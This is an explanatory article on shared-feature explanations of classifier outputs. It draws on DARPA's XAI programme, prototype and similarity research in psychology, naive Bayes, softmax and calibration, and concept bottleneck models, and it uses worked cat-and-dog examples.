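# Explaining a classification by the features an object shares with its predicted class

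## What does a shared-feature explanation say?

A classifier is a program that assigns an object, such as a photograph, a medical scan or an email, to one group from a fixed list. It usually estimates the probability that its answer is correct. Some classifiers also report what the object has in common with other members of the group. This report is a shared-feature explanation, and its designers hope it will help people judge the answer better than the label and probability alone would.

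The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, illustrated the idea with a cat. In August 2016 it called for proposals for its Explainable AI (XAI) programme. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a later progress update by the programme's manager, David Gunning, presents the programme's aim on a slide with two panels. Under "Today", a trained system outputs "This is a cat (p = .93)", and the user is left asking why the system did that, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds or fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. Under "Tomorrow", the system outputs that this is a cat and that it has fur, whiskers and claws, followed by the line "It has this feature:" and a detail of a picture. Statements such as "I know when to trust you" replace the user's questions.

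The "Tomorrow" panel doesn't show the probability, but this probably wasn't a decision to drop it, since DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) told applicants that a system should convey its uncertainty and confidence level. A system that followed both documents would show the probability and the list together.

The slide, headed "What Are We Trying To Do?", described a goal. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed prospective applicants an earlier version of the diagram, with the same questions but a box for a "Decision or Recommendation" instead of the cat. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described some research as promising but none as a complete solution. The program's research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning,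 Vorm and colleagues, 2021).

DARPA saw the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Early AI systems drew logical inferences from symbols that people could more or less read, so they could print a trace of their steps as the basis for an explanation. Machine learning replaced those systems because it worked better, but its models build their own internal representations, which people find hard to read. DARPA wanted explanations for people who know the subject but not machine learning. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) give the example of an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue when many are false alarms.

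For such a user, DARPA required "an understandable rationale for the machine's decision", which did not have to be persuasive. The user has to understand the rationale, and it has to be the actual basis for the machine's decision. "It has fur, whiskers and claws" is easy to understand, but whether it gives that basis depends on how the system produced the sentence.

### From pixels to "cat"

A classifier's classes are the groups it can choose from. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes categorization as treating different things as the same, as a classifier does when it labels tabbies, Siamese and Persians "cat". Developers train the classifier on correctly labeled examples. For a new photograph, it divides a total probability of 1 among its classes, so if "cat" gets 0.93, the others share the remaining 0.07.

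A feature is a property that an object can have or lack, such as whiskers. A neural network that classifies images starts from the brightness and colour of each pixel and applies a long series of simple calculations, arranged in layers, whose settings come from training. The early layers respond to simple shapes, and later ones to more complex structures. Near the end, the network has turned the photograph into a list of several hundred numbers or more, and it computes the probabilities from that list. Most such networks have no step that checks for whiskers, then for fur, and adds up the results.

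Those numbers work like coordinates. Two coordinates fix a point on a map, and several hundred fix a point in the network's latent space, which nobody can draw but where distances are just as easy to calculate. Training tends to move pictures of the same class close together in this space, so a new cat photograph ends up near the old ones. But no single coordinate has to stand for whiskers. The network can reach 0.93 without ever computing a value that a person would recognise as indicating whiskers, so producing a list of features takes extra work.

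A system can produce a shared-feature explanation by comparing the new picture with prototypes, which are stored examples, or parts of examples, that represent a class. It measures how close the picture, or a patch of it, is to each prototype in latent space, and can then display the closest match. The picture detail on DARPA's slide could come from a comparison like this, with a patch of the new photograph shown beside a patch from a cat in the training data.

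The idea of a prototype has an older history in psychology and, before that, in philosophy. On the traditional view, a category is defined by a set of features that all its members, and only its members, have. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that many categories have no such set. Board games, ball games and patience overlap in various ways but share no single feature. He called this pattern family resemblance, because relatives may share a build, a gait or an eye colour without any trait that the whole family has. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, turned this into a testable hypothesis that the members people find most typical of a category have the most attributes in common with its other members and the fewest in common with other categories. Participants listed attributes for items whose typicality other people had already rated. The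 ratings correlated strongly with how widely an item's attributes occurred among the other members. This is evidence about how people organise categories, and a neural network need not organise them the same way. But it does suggest why a list like the one on the slide feels natural to a human reader, even though an animal can lack any item on it and still be a cat.

### Words and pictures, before and after

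Fur, whiskers and claws are named features because each has a word for it. "This feature" is a shown feature, which the system only points to in a picture. In Gunning's 2017 update, a DARPA-funded team at the defence contractor Raytheon BBN drew a finer distinction between four modes of explanation: statements in natural language, visualizations that highlight parts of the data, cases that serve as examples, and rejections of alternative answers. The slide's named features are statements. Its picture detail is a visualization, and would also be a case if it came from a training image. Nothing on the slide rejects an alternative, although one of the user's questions is "Why not something else?"

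Other slides in the same update have examples of both types. One caption uses only named features, identifying a bird as a downy woodpecker because it has black and white plumage and a red spot on its crown. A team at Rutgers University proposed explaining the label "angry" for a photograph of a face by showing faces it resembles next to faces it does not.

Words have meanings that the reader already knows, but somebody has to choose the vocabulary, and the system can't report anything outside it. Pictures don't have that limit, but the reader has to guess which property matters. If the detail on the slide were an ear, the match could be based on its pointed shape, its colour, the texture of the fur or the dark background behind it.

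Explanations also differ in when they are produced. A classifier can compute the features first and derive the class from them, so the listed features are an actual step in the calculation. Or a separate procedure can write the explanation after the classifier has produced its answer. Researchers call this second kind post hoc. Gunning and Aha mention both post hoc and "introspective" explanations in the work of DARPA's team at Berkeley.

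DARPA's call for proposals invited both approaches. One post hoc option was to train a second network to generate explanations, much as engineers train networks to caption images, without explicitly identifying the original network's features. Another was to treat the classifier as a black box, observe which inputs lead to which outputs, and fit a simpler model to the pattern. DARPA also suggested using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations.

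Post hoc methods can work with almost any existing classifier. DARPA believed that the most accurate methods tended to be the hardest to explain, so it had reason to want explanations that did not require changing the classifier. The risk is that a post hoc explanation may not reflect what led the classifier to its answer. In the captioning approach, a second network trained on descriptions of cats will learn that they mention whiskers. It can then write "whiskers" under every picture that the classifier labels "cat", and this will usually be true of the animal, whether or not the classifier used whiskers. Building the features into the prediction removes this particular risk, but the score labelled "whiskers" may still not respond to whiskers.

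### Five claims in one sentence

A reader can interpret "This is a cat: it has fur, whiskers and claws" as at least five different claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it amounts to for the cat | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | This animal has whiskers | The animal, or a clear picture of it |
| Typicality | Cats usually have whiskers | A good sample of cats |
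| Use | The prediction "cat" depended on the whiskers | Experiments on the model |
| Distinctiveness | Whiskers are more common in cats than in rival classes | A good sample of cats and of the rivals |
| Sufficiency | Any input with fur, whiskers and claws would get the prediction "cat" | The model's predictions for other inputs with those features |

A user who has only the photograph and the sentence can check presence, and can use general knowledge to judge typicality and distinctiveness. Use and sufficiency are claims about the model, so the user can't check them from the photograph or from knowledge of cats.

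An unusual cat can lack a feature that is typical of cats, or have one that is atypical. The Sphynx is a hairless breed, so if a system outputs "it has fur" for a Sphynx, the feature is typical of the class but absent from the animal. A Manx cat with no tail is the opposite case, because "it has no tail" is true of this animal but false of most cats. We would expect mistakes like the Sphynx one from a system that infers features from the class. According to OECS, categorizing something as an apple lets us infer that it will bruise if dropped. In the same way, a program can infer fur from the label "cat" without detecting any in the picture.

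DARPA's slide lists claws, but cats retract their claws, so a photograph of a resting cat often shows none. The claims of presence and typicality are still true, because the animal has claws and so do nearly all cats. But if the photograph shows no claws, the prediction cannot have depended on them, so the claim of use is false. Researchers call an explanation faithful when its claim of use is true, so a list of features can describe the animal accurately without being faithful.

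Gunning described a case of this to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. Researchers examined which parts of the pictures a classifier used to tell wolves from huskies. They found that it answered "wolf" in response to snow, which was in all the wolf photographs and none of the husky photographs. If someone had attached a post hoc list of features to that classifier, such as pointed ears, a long muzzle and thick fur, every item could have been present and typical, but the list would not have warned the user that a husky in snow was likely to be classified as a wolf. The case does not establish how often this happens, though the error is more likely when snow matches the training labels so closely.

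Testing whether a network uses a feature requires intervening on that feature. Gunning and Aha describe a team led by Charles River Analytics that probed a network for human-defined concepts, then systematically included or removed those concepts and recorded the effect on the output. For the cat, this would mean editing the whiskers out of the photograph and seeing whether the probability falls from 0.93. A fall would still need careful interpretation, because a clumsy edit may lower the probability just by making the picture look strange.

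A feature's distinctiveness depends on the alternatives. Typicality corresponds to the first half of Rosch and Mervis's hypothesis, having attributes in common with the category, and distinctiveness to the second, having few in common with other categories. Fur separates cats from goldfish and lizards very well, but fur, whiskers and claws do not separate cats from dogs, which have all three. The woodpecker caption has the same weakness, because the hairy woodpecker, a larger species, has nearly the same plumage, and its males also have a red patch on the head. A feature can also be distinctive without being typical. Most cats do not have a tortoiseshell coat, but an animal that has one is far more likely to be a cat than a dog. How far such a feature should move the probability depends on how common it is in each class.

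How distinctive a feature is also depends on which objects one counts. Snow was as distinctive as a feature can be in the wolf classifier's training pictures. It is much less distinctive among wolves and huskies in general, which are the animals a user outside the laboratory would care about.

Sufficiency is a stronger claim than distinctiveness. Vertical slit pupils are more common in cats than in dogs, so they count in favour of "cat", but foxes have them too, and a classifier that recognises foxes should not answer "cat" whenever it detects them. Similarly, the slide's three named features, fur, whiskers and claws, cannot be sufficient for "cat" in any classifier that also recognises dogs, because it must answer "dog" for some inputs that have all three. If the prediction for the cat was right, something besides these three features contributed to it, perhaps the unnamed "feature" in the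 picture.

A list of features can also be sufficient for a prediction when the classifier doesn't use those features. Suppose a broken classifier outputs "cat" for every picture. Any picture showing fur, whiskers and claws gets the prediction "cat", so the claim of sufficiency is true, but the claim of use is false because the classifier would also output "cat" for a photograph of a teapot.

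## How much does a shared feature count towards the probability?

A feature that nearly every cat has can add nothing to the probability that an animal is a cat, because that probability also depends on the rival classes. Someone who reads "cat (0.93): it has fur, whiskers and claws" may instead assume that each feature adds something to the 0.93, and that an animal with more of a cat's features would get a higher number. Measures of resemblance do work roughly like this.

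### Measuring what objects share

Rosch and Mervis used the attribute lists from their typicality study to score how much an item has in common with the rest of its category. The lists covered six everyday categories, such as furniture, vehicles and fruit, with 20 items in each. For each item, 20 of the 400 participating psychology students listed attributes. Two judges removed attributes that were clearly false and added some that the students had missed. Each attribute's weight, from 1 to 20, is the number of items in the category that have it, and an item's family resemblance score is the sum of its attributes' weights. If 14 of the 20 vehicles have wheels, wheels add 14 to a car's score, while an attribute that only the car has adds 1.

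The rank correlation between these scores and the typicality ratings, which would be 1 for identical orders, ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. It barely changed when Rosch and Mervis used the logarithms of the weights, so the result doesn't depend on exactly how much each additional item adds. They also tried pictures instead of words, with 15 each of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, and found correlations from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars.

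Four of the six categories had one attribute that belonged to all 20 items, and the other two had none. Even a universal attribute could be little help in telling a category from others. For example, "you eat it" is true of all fruit, but also of bread. The five most typical vehicles, however, had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had 2. Students who heard about the results still felt sure that each category had many attributes common to all its members, even when they couldn't think of one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis suspected that when people hear a category's name, they think of its most typical members, which do have a lot in common. Narrower categories such as "chair" had many more attributes common to every member, and "cat" is probably closer to "chair" than to "furniture" in this respect.

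An important limitation of the score for classification is that it ignores other categories. Fur adds the same amount to a cat's score whether or not dogs also have fur. Rosch and Mervis connected their idea to another quantity, cue validity, which is a feature's frequency in the category divided by its total frequency in all the relevant categories. If cats and dogs are the only relevant categories and equally many of each have fur, the cue validity of fur for "cat" is one half, no better than a coin toss. Rosch and Mervis expected family resemblance and cue validity to be correlated in natural categories, which tend to form where members share a lot with each other and little with outsiders. But developers choose a classifier's classes, and they may well want it to separate two classes that have nearly everything in common.

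A measure can also subtract what the objects don't share. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, proposed the contrast model, which scores the similarity of an object a to an object b:

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

Here A and B are the sets of features that a and b have. A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and the nonnegative weights θ, α and β set how much each of these three sets matters. Similarity rises with the features the objects share and falls with those that only one of them has.

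A shared-feature explanation corresponds to the first term alone. "It has fur, whiskers and claws" leaves out any features this animal has that cats lack, and any that cats have that it lacks. In one of Tversky's experiments, leaving out such features would have made little difference. Forty-eight people rated the similarity of every pair among 12 vehicles, and another 40 listed the vehicles' features. The number of shared features had a correlation of 0.68 with the ratings, and adding the number of unshared features raised it only to 0.72. The correlation for shared features alone rose to 0.84 when Tversky gave a feature more weight if many participants had listed it and less if many of the vehicles had it. In Rosch and Mervis's score, a feature gains weight as more of the items have it. Their score measures how well an item represents its category, while Tversky was comparing pairs within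 a set.

The weights also depend on the question. Tversky asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. He asked another group which pair was more different, and 70% also chose the Germanys. People knew more about the Germanys, so they could think of more shared features and more unshared ones. Tversky's explanation is that they attended more to the shared features when judging similarity. A list of shared features therefore suits the question "What is this like?" better than "Why not something else?", one of the questions on DARPA's slide.

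How much a shared feature counts also depends on which objects are being compared. Tversky argued that a feature has no diagnostic value if every object in the set has it, because it can't help to sort them. "Real" is useless for sorting actual animals, but it becomes useful once the set includes centaurs and mermaids. He tested the idea by asking people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% picked Sweden and 36% Hungary. When he replaced Poland with Norway, Sweden fell to 14% and Hungary rose to 60%. Including Norway made it natural to divide the set by whether a country was Scandinavian.

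Exemplar models, which psychologists developed to explain how people categorize, produce a probability, unlike Tversky's score or Rosch and Mervis's. The best known, Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, stores every labeled example it has been given and compares a new object with all of them. Similarity is 1 for an identical object and shrinks exponentially with distance. To calculate the probability that an object is a cat rather than a dog, the model adds up the object's similarities to the stored cats, does the same for the stored dogs, and divides the cat total by the sum of both totals. Suppose an animal's similarities to three stored cats are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and to three stored dogs 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The totals are 1.9 and 0.6, so the probability of "cat" is 1.9 / 2.5 = 0.76.

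The answer now also depends on the dogs, including how many are stored. With 27 stored dogs instead of three, and the same mix of similarities, the dog total is 5.4 and the probability of "cat" falls to 0.26, although the animal resembles the cats as much as before. Real exemplar models often include extra weights that can correct for this.

### Somebody has to choose the features

All of these measures start from a list of features, or a way of measuring distance, that someone or something has already selected. In 1969, the pattern recognition theorist Satosi Watanabe showed why we can't make them more objective by counting everything that two objects have in common. He called his result the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

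A small case shows how it works. Take three objects: Tom, a black cat; Felix, a white cat; and a white teapot. A predicate is anything that can be true or false of an object, such as "has whiskers". For counting purposes, two predicates are the same if they are true of exactly the same objects, so there is one predicate for each way of picking out some, all or none of the three. That makes eight:

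| True of | A predicate that picks them out |
|---|---|
| None of them | Black, without whiskers |
| Tom | Black |
| Felix | White, with whiskers |
| The teapot | Without whiskers |
| Tom and Felix | With whiskers |
| Tom and the teapot | Either black with whiskers or white without |
| Felix and the teapot | White |
| All three | White or with whiskers |

Tom and Felix share exactly two predicates, "with whiskers" and the one that is true of everything. Tom and the teapot also share two, and so do Felix and the teapot. By this count, a cat is as similar to a teapot as to another cat. In general, for n objects there are 2ⁿ predicates, and any two objects share a quarter of them. For ten objects, this is 256 out of 1,024.

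We can't use logic alone to show that "either black with whiskers or white without" isn't a real feature. A language could have a single word for it, say "blorp", and no word for "black". Its speakers would describe a black object as "either blorp with whiskers or not blorp and without", and they could object that black isn't a real feature. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, grouped his theorem with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman about "grue", an invented word for things that are green if examined before some date and blue otherwise. In both cases, the result depends on which predicates we take as basic.

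Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, finds the conclusion "barely believable" and looks for a way to avoid it. One option is to deny that every predicate corresponds to a property, but Blumson argues that several well-known versions of this view don't help. The philosopher David Armstrong's version, for example, allows each object at most one property, so any two different objects resemble each other to the same degree, zero. Blumson's own solution is to weight properties by how natural or important they are.

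Goodman (1972) had already considered this solution and doubted it. *Seven Strictures on Similarity* gives the same counting argument, leaving out the predicate that is true of nothing, and then allows that we might count only important properties. Goodman objects that importance changes with every shift of context and interest. At an airport check-in, a spectator may group the baggage by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers care about who owns it and where it's going. In another example, two glasses hold colourless liquid and one holds red. The colourless two look most alike, but one contains water and the other hydrochloric acid, while the red liquid is water with a drop of vegetable dye. A thirsty person would group the two glasses of water together.

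Goodman also argued that the word "similar" is unnecessary once we name the respect in which two things are similar. Saying that two animals are alike in having whiskers just means that both have whiskers. On this view, "it resembles cats in having fur, whiskers and claws" adds nothing to the claims of presence and typicality, two of the five that a reader can take from the list. It gives no reason for choosing these features over others.

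The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin raised the same problem in 1985, pointing out that plums and lawnmowers both weigh less than 10,000 kg, both weigh less than 10,001 kg, and so on indefinitely. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) quotes their conclusion that similarity may be as much a consequence of having a category as a cause of it. *On the similarity of features* raises a related objection to Tversky, that people identify features by judging similarity. To say that a cat and a dog both have whiskers, someone must already have decided that their bristles are alike enough to count as the same feature.

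Classification is still possible, but somebody must choose which features count. According to the pattern-recognition blog 37steps, it needs "somebody with a good idea about the features to choose". For named features, that may be the person who writes the vocabulary. In a neural network, training does much of the selecting by giving weight to whatever separates the labelled examples, but people choose the examples and the labels. In the case of the wolves and huskies, those choices led the classifier to rely on snow.

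### Adding up the evidence

Once the features are fixed, probability theory gives a definite answer to how much each one should count. For two classes, the answer is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of one class divided by the probability of the other. Odds of 1 correspond to a probability of one half, and odds of 3 to three quarters. Bayes' rule for cats and dogs is:

odds of cat given the features = starting odds × P(features | cat) / P(features | dog)

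P(features | cat) is the proportion of cats that have this combination of features. It is hard to estimate directly, because 30 yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations and most of them will never occur in the training data. Naive Bayes avoids this problem by assuming that the features are independent within each class, so that, for example, cats with claws are as likely to have whiskers as cats without. Under this assumption, the proportion for a combination is the product of the proportions for the single features, and the fraction becomes a product of likelihood ratios, one for each feature. A feature's likelihood ratio is how common it is among cats divided by how common it is among dogs.

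Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log odds = log starting odds + log ratio for fur + log ratio for whiskers + …

With logarithms to base 2, a feature that contributes +1 doubles the odds, one that contributes −1 halves them, and one that contributes 0 leaves them unchanged.

The frequencies in the example below are invented. The animal is equally likely to be a cat or a dog at the start. The last column gives the probability of "cat" after each feature.

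| Feature | Share of cats | Share of dogs | Likelihood ratio | Log ratio | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Whiskers | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Claws | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Slit pupils | 0.88 | 0.07 | 12.57 | 3.65 | 0.93 |

Fur, whiskers and claws together raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.51. Slit pupils then raise it to 0.93. A system that output "cat (0.93): it has fur, whiskers and claws" would have listed three true and typical features and left out the one responsible for most of the increase. A family resemblance score would rank the features in almost the reverse order, because it gives more weight to features that more cats have. In a sample of 100 cats, fur and claws would get a weight of 99 each, whiskers 98 and slit pupils 88.

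Absent features also affect the probability. For an animal without whiskers, the likelihood ratio is 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4, a log ratio of −1.3, so missing whiskers would count against "cat" about 30 times as heavily as their presence counts in favour. Nearly all cats and dogs have whiskers, so having them barely favours "cat", but dogs in the example lack them more than twice as often as cats do. A list of shared features can't show the evidence from absent ones.

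A shared feature can even count against the predicted class. In *Explaining Naïve Bayes Classifications*, Szafron, Greiner and colleagues present a tool that shows biologists why a classifier assigned a protein to a functional group, by displaying the terms of the sum as coloured bars. The classifier, Proteome Analyst, had learned from 2,539 proteins with 1,259 possible features. For one protein, it gave "transport and binding proteins" a probability of 0.774 and the runner-up, "cellular processes", 0.188. In base-2 logarithms, the feature "potassium transport" contributed about 5 in favour of the winner over the runner-up, and "inner membrane" contributed 2.7. But another of the protein's features, ipr001757, contributed −1.0 because, although some transport and binding proteins in the training data have it, it is about twice as common among proteins for cellular processes.

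The tool's graph has separate bars for only five features and combines the other 1,254 into one. In this case the combined bar favoured the runner-up by about 1.5, enough to outweigh some of the features shown separately. Szafron and colleagues stress that the total is what matters in the end, not the contribution of a single feature. A plain list of the protein's features would have included ipr001757 next to "inner membrane" without showing that one supported the prediction and the other counted against it.

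Naive Bayes computes the probability from these terms, so the bars show how the classifier reached its answer. The answer can still be wrong, because the independence assumption is often false. Suppose the developers add "pupils taller than they are wide" to the cat example. Almost the same animals have this feature as have slit pupils, so it adds almost no information. But naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 12.57 again, and the probability rises from 0.93 to 0.99. A long list of closely related features can therefore make the classifier overconfident, and perhaps also someone reading the list.

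The starting odds also matter. In a place where dogs are nine times as common as cats, the starting odds are 1 to 9 and the log starting odds are −3.2. The four features still contribute 3.7 in total, but the probability of "cat" is now 0.60 instead of 0.93. When dogs are more common, the 7% of dogs that have slit pupils make up a larger share of the animals with slit pupils.

### Reading resemblance as probability

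People often don't make that last correction, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told one group of participants that a set of 100 people contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. Everyone then read the same short descriptions, said to be of people from this set, and estimated how likely each person was to be an engineer. One description was of a careful man who had no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

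By Bayes' rule, the odds of an engineer should be 5.4 times as high in the group with 70 engineers, however strongly the puzzles suggest an engineer. If people in the other group answer 50%, people in this one should answer about 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%. When there was no description to read, participants used the proportions correctly and answered 30% and 70%. When a description contained nothing relevant to either profession, they answered about 50% in both groups, as if they had ignored the proportions.

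In another experiment from the same paper, psychology graduate students read a personality sketch of a student named Tom W. and ranked nine fields of study by how likely he was to be in each. A second group ranked the fields by how much Tom W. resembled a typical student in them, and a third estimated how many students each field had. The likelihood rankings correlated 0.97 with resemblance and −0.65 with the estimated size of the field. Kahneman and Tversky called judging likelihood in this way the representativeness heuristic. *Using Tversky's contrast model to investigate how features of similarity affect judgments of likelihood* (Galesic, Goode and colleagues, 2018) describes it as using judgments of similarity as a basis for judgments of likelihood.

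Participants didn't neglect the proportions entirely, since their answers shifted by five points in the right direction. Gerd Gigerenzer, Wolfgang Hell and Hartmut Blank found in 1988 that people gave the proportions more weight when they drew the descriptions from an urn themselves. These experiments used sketches of people and no classifier, but a list of shared features resembles a personality sketch because it shows how well the object fits a class and leaves out how common the class is. Even if the classifier's probability accounts for how common the class is, a user who judges by the list instead may be more certain than the evidence allows.

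### A high probability without a close match

Neural networks usually don't multiply likelihood ratios, but their last step has a similar effect. The network computes a score for each class, which can be any number, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of the first class is:

p₁ = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃)

The constant e is about 2.718. Raising it to the power of a score always gives a positive number, and dividing each of these numbers by their total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

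Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, and a photograph gets the scores (4, 0, 0). Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, the softmax probability of "cat" is 54.6 / 56.6, or 0.96. Another photograph gets (14, 10, 10). All three scores are higher by 10, so every term in the fraction is e¹⁰ times as large, the factor cancels, and the probability of "cat" is again 0.96. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

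In a classifier that computes its scores from similarity to prototypes, the photograph with scores (14, 10, 10) closely matches something in every class and matches cats best. The one with (4, 0, 0) weakly matches cats and nothing else, and might not show an animal at all. In an ordinary network, the overall level of the scores may mean little, because training with softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In either case, a probability of 0.96 means that "cat" scored much higher than the other classes on the list, but the object may still fit the class poorly.

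The exemplar model has the same property. If the animal were so strange that all six of its similarities were a hundred times smaller, the totals would be 0.019 and 0.006, and the probability of "cat" would still be 0.76. Naive Bayes has it too. If the animal with slit pupils also had hooves, and one cat in a million and one dog in a million had hooves, the likelihood ratio for hooves would be 1. The classifier would still give 0.93, although the animal would almost certainly be neither a cat nor a dog. A shared-feature explanation would leave out the hooves because they aren't a feature the animal shares with cats, even though a user who read "hooves" in a list of features would know that something was wrong.

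Even for photographs that do show one of the classes, the 0.93 may not be accurate. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 93% of the predictions it makes with probability 0.93 are right. Researchers check this by grouping predictions by stated probability and counting how many in each group are correct. Calibration is a property of the whole group, so it can't show whether a particular prediction rests on good reasons. If half of all the animals are cats, a classifier that gives every animal a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which ones are cats. A classifier that is calibrated in one setting can also be miscalibrated in another. Suppose the naive Bayes classifier gives 0.93 when cats and dogs are equally common. Where dogs are nine times as common, it would be right about such animals only 60% of the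 time, unless someone updated its starting odds.

Chuan Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the image classifiers of the time were overconfident. Temperature scaling, a simple correction that divides all the scores by the same number before softmax, removed much of the error. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), Achim Hekler, Lukas Kuhn and Florian Buettner tested newer image models trained on very large collections of pictures. These models tended to be underconfident on pictures like those in their training data, and were better calibrated than older models on pictures that differed. Corrections worked well on the familiar kind of picture, but were unreliable on very different ones and sometimes made calibration worse.

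Temperature scaling can change the probability a lot without changing any of the features a shared-feature explanation would list. Dividing the scores (4, 0, 0) by 2 lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.96 to 0.79, while the photograph, the predicted class and the features the animal shares with cats stay the same.

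## How can a classifier predict from named features?

A classifier that predicts the class from named features must detect those features and connect them to the classes. Researchers have built such classifiers using a hand-made table of features, networks trained on labelled features, and feature lists from a language model. Their papers call the features attributes, concepts or descriptors.

### Looking up the class in a table

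*Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) presents attribute-based classification, a method for classifying animals for which there are no training pictures. The method makes up for the missing pictures with a table of which animals have which features. The data consist of 30,475 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, according to *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), a page from ISTA, the Austrian research institute that hosts them. The table has 85 features for each kind and goes back to a 1991 study by the psychologist Daniel Osherson and colleagues.

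In the more accurate of the method's two versions, developers train a separate detector for each feature, using pictures of other animals. For a new picture, each detector outputs the probability that its feature is there. The classifier then picks the class whose row in the table fits these probabilities best. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) gives the rule:

predicted class = the class c with the largest ∏ₘ p(aₘᶜ | x) / p(aₘᶜ)

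Here x is the picture and aₘᶜ is the table's entry, yes or no, for feature m in class c. The top of the fraction is the probability the detector gives to that entry, and the bottom is how common the entry is among the training animals. The symbol ∏ means the classifier multiplies the fractions for all the features.

Suppose 10% of the training animals have stripes, and the stripe detector outputs 0.8. Every striped class gets a factor of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, and every class without stripes gets 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22. If 90% of the animals have a tail and the tail detector outputs 0.9, the factor is 1 for every class, so the tail does not affect the prediction. Like naive Bayes, the rule treats features as independent, an assumption that *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* (2015) describes as generally incorrect.

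The method classified 40.5% of pictures correctly when choosing among ten new animals, according to course slides by Gao (2016) that share the paper's title. Guessing would get 10%, and an ordinary classifier trained on pictures of these animals got 65.9%. By 2017, newer methods did much better, and *Zero-Shot Learning* included this one mainly for its historical importance.

The table describes kinds of animal, so all pictures of one kind get the same feature labels, whatever they show. Gao gives "eats bamboo" as an example of a feature. A detector can learn what bamboo-eating animals look like, but it then infers the diet from the animal's appearance. A high score reflects what is typical of such animals, even if the explanation presents the feature as something found in the picture.

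### Scoring the features, then the class

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the table with a step that the network learns. A concept bottleneck model has the form:

y = f(g(x))

The first part, g, turns the picture x into one score per named feature. The second part, f, turns those scores into a prediction y. The features form a bottleneck because f receives only their scores. Developers can turn almost any image network into such a model by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per feature, provided they have training examples labelled with both the class and the features.

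In the invented example below, f is a single layer of weights. To get a class's total, it multiplies each feature's score by that class's weight for the feature and adds the results.

| Feature | Score | Added to "cat" | Added to "dog" | Added to "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 1.00 | 1.00 × 2 = 2.00 | 1.00 × 2 = 2.00 | 1.00 × 2 = 2.00 |
| Slit pupils | 0.95 | 0.95 × 4 = 3.80 | 0.95 × −1 = −0.95 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 |
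| Floppy ears | 0.10 | 0.10 × −2 = −0.20 | 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 | 0.10 × −2 = −0.20 |
| Total | | 5.60 | 1.25 | 2.75 |

Softmax turns these totals into probabilities of 0.93 for "cat", 0.05 for "fox" and 0.01 for "dog". The system can then explain its prediction by listing the features that added most to the highest total, as in "This is a cat (0.93): it has slit pupils and whiskers."

The whiskers added 2 to the cat total and to each of the other totals, and softmax depends only on the differences between totals. If the whisker score were 0, the probability would still be 0.93. So even in a model that calculates everything from named features, a list of the largest contributions can include a feature that made no difference to the prediction.

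The user can also correct a score. If she sees that the pupils are round, she can set "slit pupils" to 0. The totals become 1.8 for "cat", 2.2 for "dog" and 1.8 for "fox", and the prediction changes to "dog", with a probability of 0.43. Koh and colleagues point out that such a correction changes a number inside the model, not the animal. The correction shows that the prediction depends on the score labelled "slit pupils". For the claim of use to be true, that score must also depend on the pupils.

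Koh and colleagues tried the design on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 features such as wing colour and beak shape. They trained it in three ways. The independent version trains g and f separately, and f learns from the true feature labels. The sequential version trains g first and then trains f on the scores from g. The joint version trains both at once to minimise:

error on the class + λ × error on the features

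The number λ sets how much weight the features get. The joint version misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network and about 24% for the other two versions. All three bottleneck versions got only about 3% of the features wrong. On knee x-rays, where the model graded arthritis from ten features such as bone spurs, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy.

To simulate a radiologist's corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced feature scores with the true values. Correcting two of the ten features reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. For the birds, a large improvement required correcting several groups of features, and the simulation assumed that the person correcting them made no mistakes.

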